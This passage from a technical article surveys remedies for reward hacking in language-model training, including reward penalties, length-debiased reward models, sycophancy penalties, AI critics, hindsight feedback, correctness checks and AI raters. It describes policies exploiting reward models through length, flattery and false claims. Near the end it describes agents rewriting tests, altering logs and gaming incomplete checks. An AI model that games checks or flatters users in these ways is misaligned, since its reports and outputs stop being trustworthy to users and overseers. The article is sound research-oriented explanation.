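In practice, the cautious method limited damage more than it improved answers. With the weakest of four reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school mathematics questions made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than it was without any selection. The cautious method made it 0.9% more accurate, which was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the cautious method. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant, even though the researchers chose the best β for each case and left n at 8,192.

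In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative because it limits every high-scoring answer in the same way, whether or not the score is suspicious. They instead penalize answers according to how unfamiliar they are. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network is less accurate on unusual answers, so they use its error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtract a multiple of it from the score.

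The researchers trained the small network only on answers to school mathematics questions, then tried it on other tests too. The table shows the percentage of the time each method chose a correct answer from 512 candidates.

| Basis for choosing | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
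| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two harder ones, the best method was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most familiar answer. This is stronger evidence that the reward model was bad on those questions than that the penalty is good. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and in the paper's example of a successful correction, the rejected answer was long, wrong, and not in that format.

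Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to quality. The penalty would count against an original solution to a hard problem because it is unfamiliar. It will also rarely catch sycophancy, since flattering replies and common misconceptions are familiar.

### Keeping the reward model current

Another approach updates the reward model as the policy changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues, who described the reward model that favored apologies, developed a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states and adjusts the reward model's last layers at every training step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions judged by a language model, the method raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary training. After correction for length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer answers may explain some of the improvement.

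The method is inexpensive because it needs no new human labels. It treats the answers the reward model already scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones, so the reward model's confident mistakes can become training data.

Developers can also check reward models before training begins. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in quality from ideal training equals the covariance, across the starting policy's answers, between each answer's quality and the weight that training would give it. Shapira and colleagues use the same calculation with agreement in place of quality. A developer with a trusted measure of quality could therefore sample answers from the starting policy, compare several reward models and discard those with a predicted loss in quality.

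In two tests, about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for a good estimate of the gain in a reward model's own score. Having people judge the quality of that many answers would be expensive, and the estimate becomes less reliable under strong optimization, when exploitation is worst. The estimate is also an upper limit that real training may not reach. Best-of-n came close to it, but PPO, DPO and another common algorithm, GRPO, gained much less reward for the same KL divergence.

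### Removing length from the score

When developers know which feature a policy exploits, they can correct for it directly. The simplest correction for length subtracts a penalty from the reward for each additional word. *ODIN* (2024) instead trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum has to predict the raters' choices. Training pushes the length output to track word count and the quality output to be unrelated to it. The policy then learns from the quality output alone.

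Suppose one answer's combined score is 1 higher than another's, and 0.23 of that difference comes from length, as in the WebGPT data. The policy would then receive only 0.77 more reward for the higher-scoring answer. If two answers differed only in length, they would earn the same reward. In *ODIN*'s experiments with two reinforcement learning algorithms, a simple length penalty improved the trade-off between quality and length, and the two-output reward model improved it more.

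*RRM* (2024) aims more broadly to train a reward model that ignores such superficial features from the start. It notes that a separate length penalty gives developers another setting to tune during reinforcement learning.

Like style control on Arena, these methods can undervalue longer answers that are better. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that some developers have already overcorrected. Correcting for one feature also leaves the others open to exploitation, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they discouraged long summaries.

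### A penalty for agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt in which the user is wrong, they subtract an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees. The correct amount is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

where β is the strength of optimization, and m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights exp(βr) of agreeing answers and corrections. If agreement would not increase anyway, the penalty is zero.

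If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, m₁ is exp(0.5β) times m₀. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.5β, and dividing by β gives a penalty of 0.5 at any strength of optimization. If 30% of the starting policy's answers agree, the penalty keeps that share at 30% after training, whereas without it the share would rise to 76% at β = 4.

When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on β. In the earlier example with rare excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 4 it is zero, because training already favors the excellent corrections.

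Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did, the penalized policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't change how training ranks corrections, so a clear correction still ranks above a confusing one. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that already agrees with 30% of false beliefs will continue to do so unless the developer sets a larger penalty.

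The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong, since it would otherwise penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language model judge, a small trained classifier, or a model's internal activity. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

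Even a few missed cases can matter. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the endorsement is subtle, and the penalty stays at 0.5. At β = 4, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 41%. At β = 10, it reaches 87%, and nearly all of those answers are the subtle kind, so training with the penalty has mostly taught the model a less obvious form of sycophancy.

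Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. A single penalty for all prompts would be more practical, but it controls agreement only on average, so agreement could still rise on some topics and fall on others.

### AI critics for human raters

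None of these techniques helps when raters prefer the wrong answer because they missed an error. For that problem, OpenAI trained a language model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors hired to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

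The critic also sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A small extension of the earlier calculation, in which a rater finds the error in an incorrect answer with probability c, shows why false alarms matter. Suppose the rater also believes in a nonexistent error in the correct answer with probability f. If the rater guesses whenever both answers or neither appear to have an error, the probability of choosing the correct one is

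1/2 + (c − f)/2

Each false alarm therefore cancels one real discovery. If a critic raised c from 20% to 60% with no false alarms, the score advantage a reward model learns to give correct answers would rise from 0.41 to 1.39. If f also rose to 20%, the advantage would reach only 0.85.

These results measure error detection and do not show how much a policy improves when trained on the better ratings. The closest evidence on reward models comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, whose annotators produced much more useful labels when they had search engines, language models and a strict procedure. Critics can also share the policy's blind spots. Because OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, raters may have rewarded it for convincing false alarms.

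### Ratings after the consequences

Some mistakes in an answer become obvious only after a person has rated it. A customer wrongly told that a product has a certain feature may be pleased until the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and others from the *Machine Bullshit* team, proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen the answer's consequences. Since waiting for real consequences is slow, a language model simulates them before the answer is rated.

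Training on feedback that reflected the outcome reduced misleading behavior with both PPO and direct preference optimization. In a study with human users, models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate feedback, and earned higher satisfaction ratings. Models could therefore be more honest without losing approval when that approval reflected the outcome.

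However, the simulation has to reveal the consequences of a false claim. Suppose a false claim earns a rating of 0.9 if its consequences stay hidden and 0.1 if they appear, while an honest answer always earns 0.5. If the simulation reveals the consequences with probability s, the false claim earns 0.9 − 0.8s on average, so the honest answer earns more only if s is above one half. A simulator without the information that the product lacks the feature will reward the false claim just as an uninformed customer would.

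Real consequences can also stay hidden. They probably did for the Claude users in Sharma, McCain and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs and still gave high ratings. Delayed feedback works well for purchases, bookings and code that someone will run. It is much less useful for historical claims or moral advice, because a person may never discover the mistake.

### Correctness checks

Using a program to check answers removes human approval from the reward. If the check is sound, an assertive tone or a flattering opening won't get a wrong answer marked correct. This makes correctness checks the strongest remedy for both errors, but only where developers can write them. Such checks can't be used to judge whether advice is wise, an explanation is clear or a refusal is justified.

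Checks also leave room for exploitation within the tasks they cover. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented justification as much as careful reasoning. A policy trained this way can become more accurate while its explanations become less trustworthy.

A policy can also exploit incomplete checks. A program that fails on 5% of inputs will pass two independent tests 90% of the time. It will pass 34 tests, the average in Wen and colleagues' programming task, 17% of the time, and 100 tests less than 1% of the time. Adding tests therefore helps a great deal against ordinary mistakes, but much less against a program written to recognize the tests, and not at all if the policy can change them. Wang and colleagues' survey lists rewritten tests, altered logs and misuse of software interfaces among the exploits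 of AI agents. A developer can block some of these by keeping the tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

### Rubrics and AI raters

Rubrics cover tasks that no program can check, and their specific criteria should reduce the influence of tone and length. But no list of criteria is complete, so an answer can meet every one and still be badly organized or give dangerous advice that nobody thought to prohibit. It can also mention what a criterion requires without providing it. The medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* shows that specific criteria don't prevent overoptimization.

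AI raters address the shortage of time and money that leads people to judge carelessly. A language model doesn't tire, and it can read a 5,000-token passage for every comparison, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not do in three minutes. But Wang and colleagues describe switching to AI raters as changing the source of error more than removing it. The reward reflects one model's approximation of human values, including its preferences for certain wording, and a policy can learn to exploit those preferences.

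An AI rater also judges answers poorly when it could not have worked them out or verified them itself, and it can't determine what a particular user wanted unless the conversation makes this clear. Using judges from several companies would help in the same way as an ensemble with separate pretraining, by canceling mistakes that only one of them makes. It would do less to reduce the mistakes they share, such as the bias toward certain formats that *From Lists to Emojis* describes.
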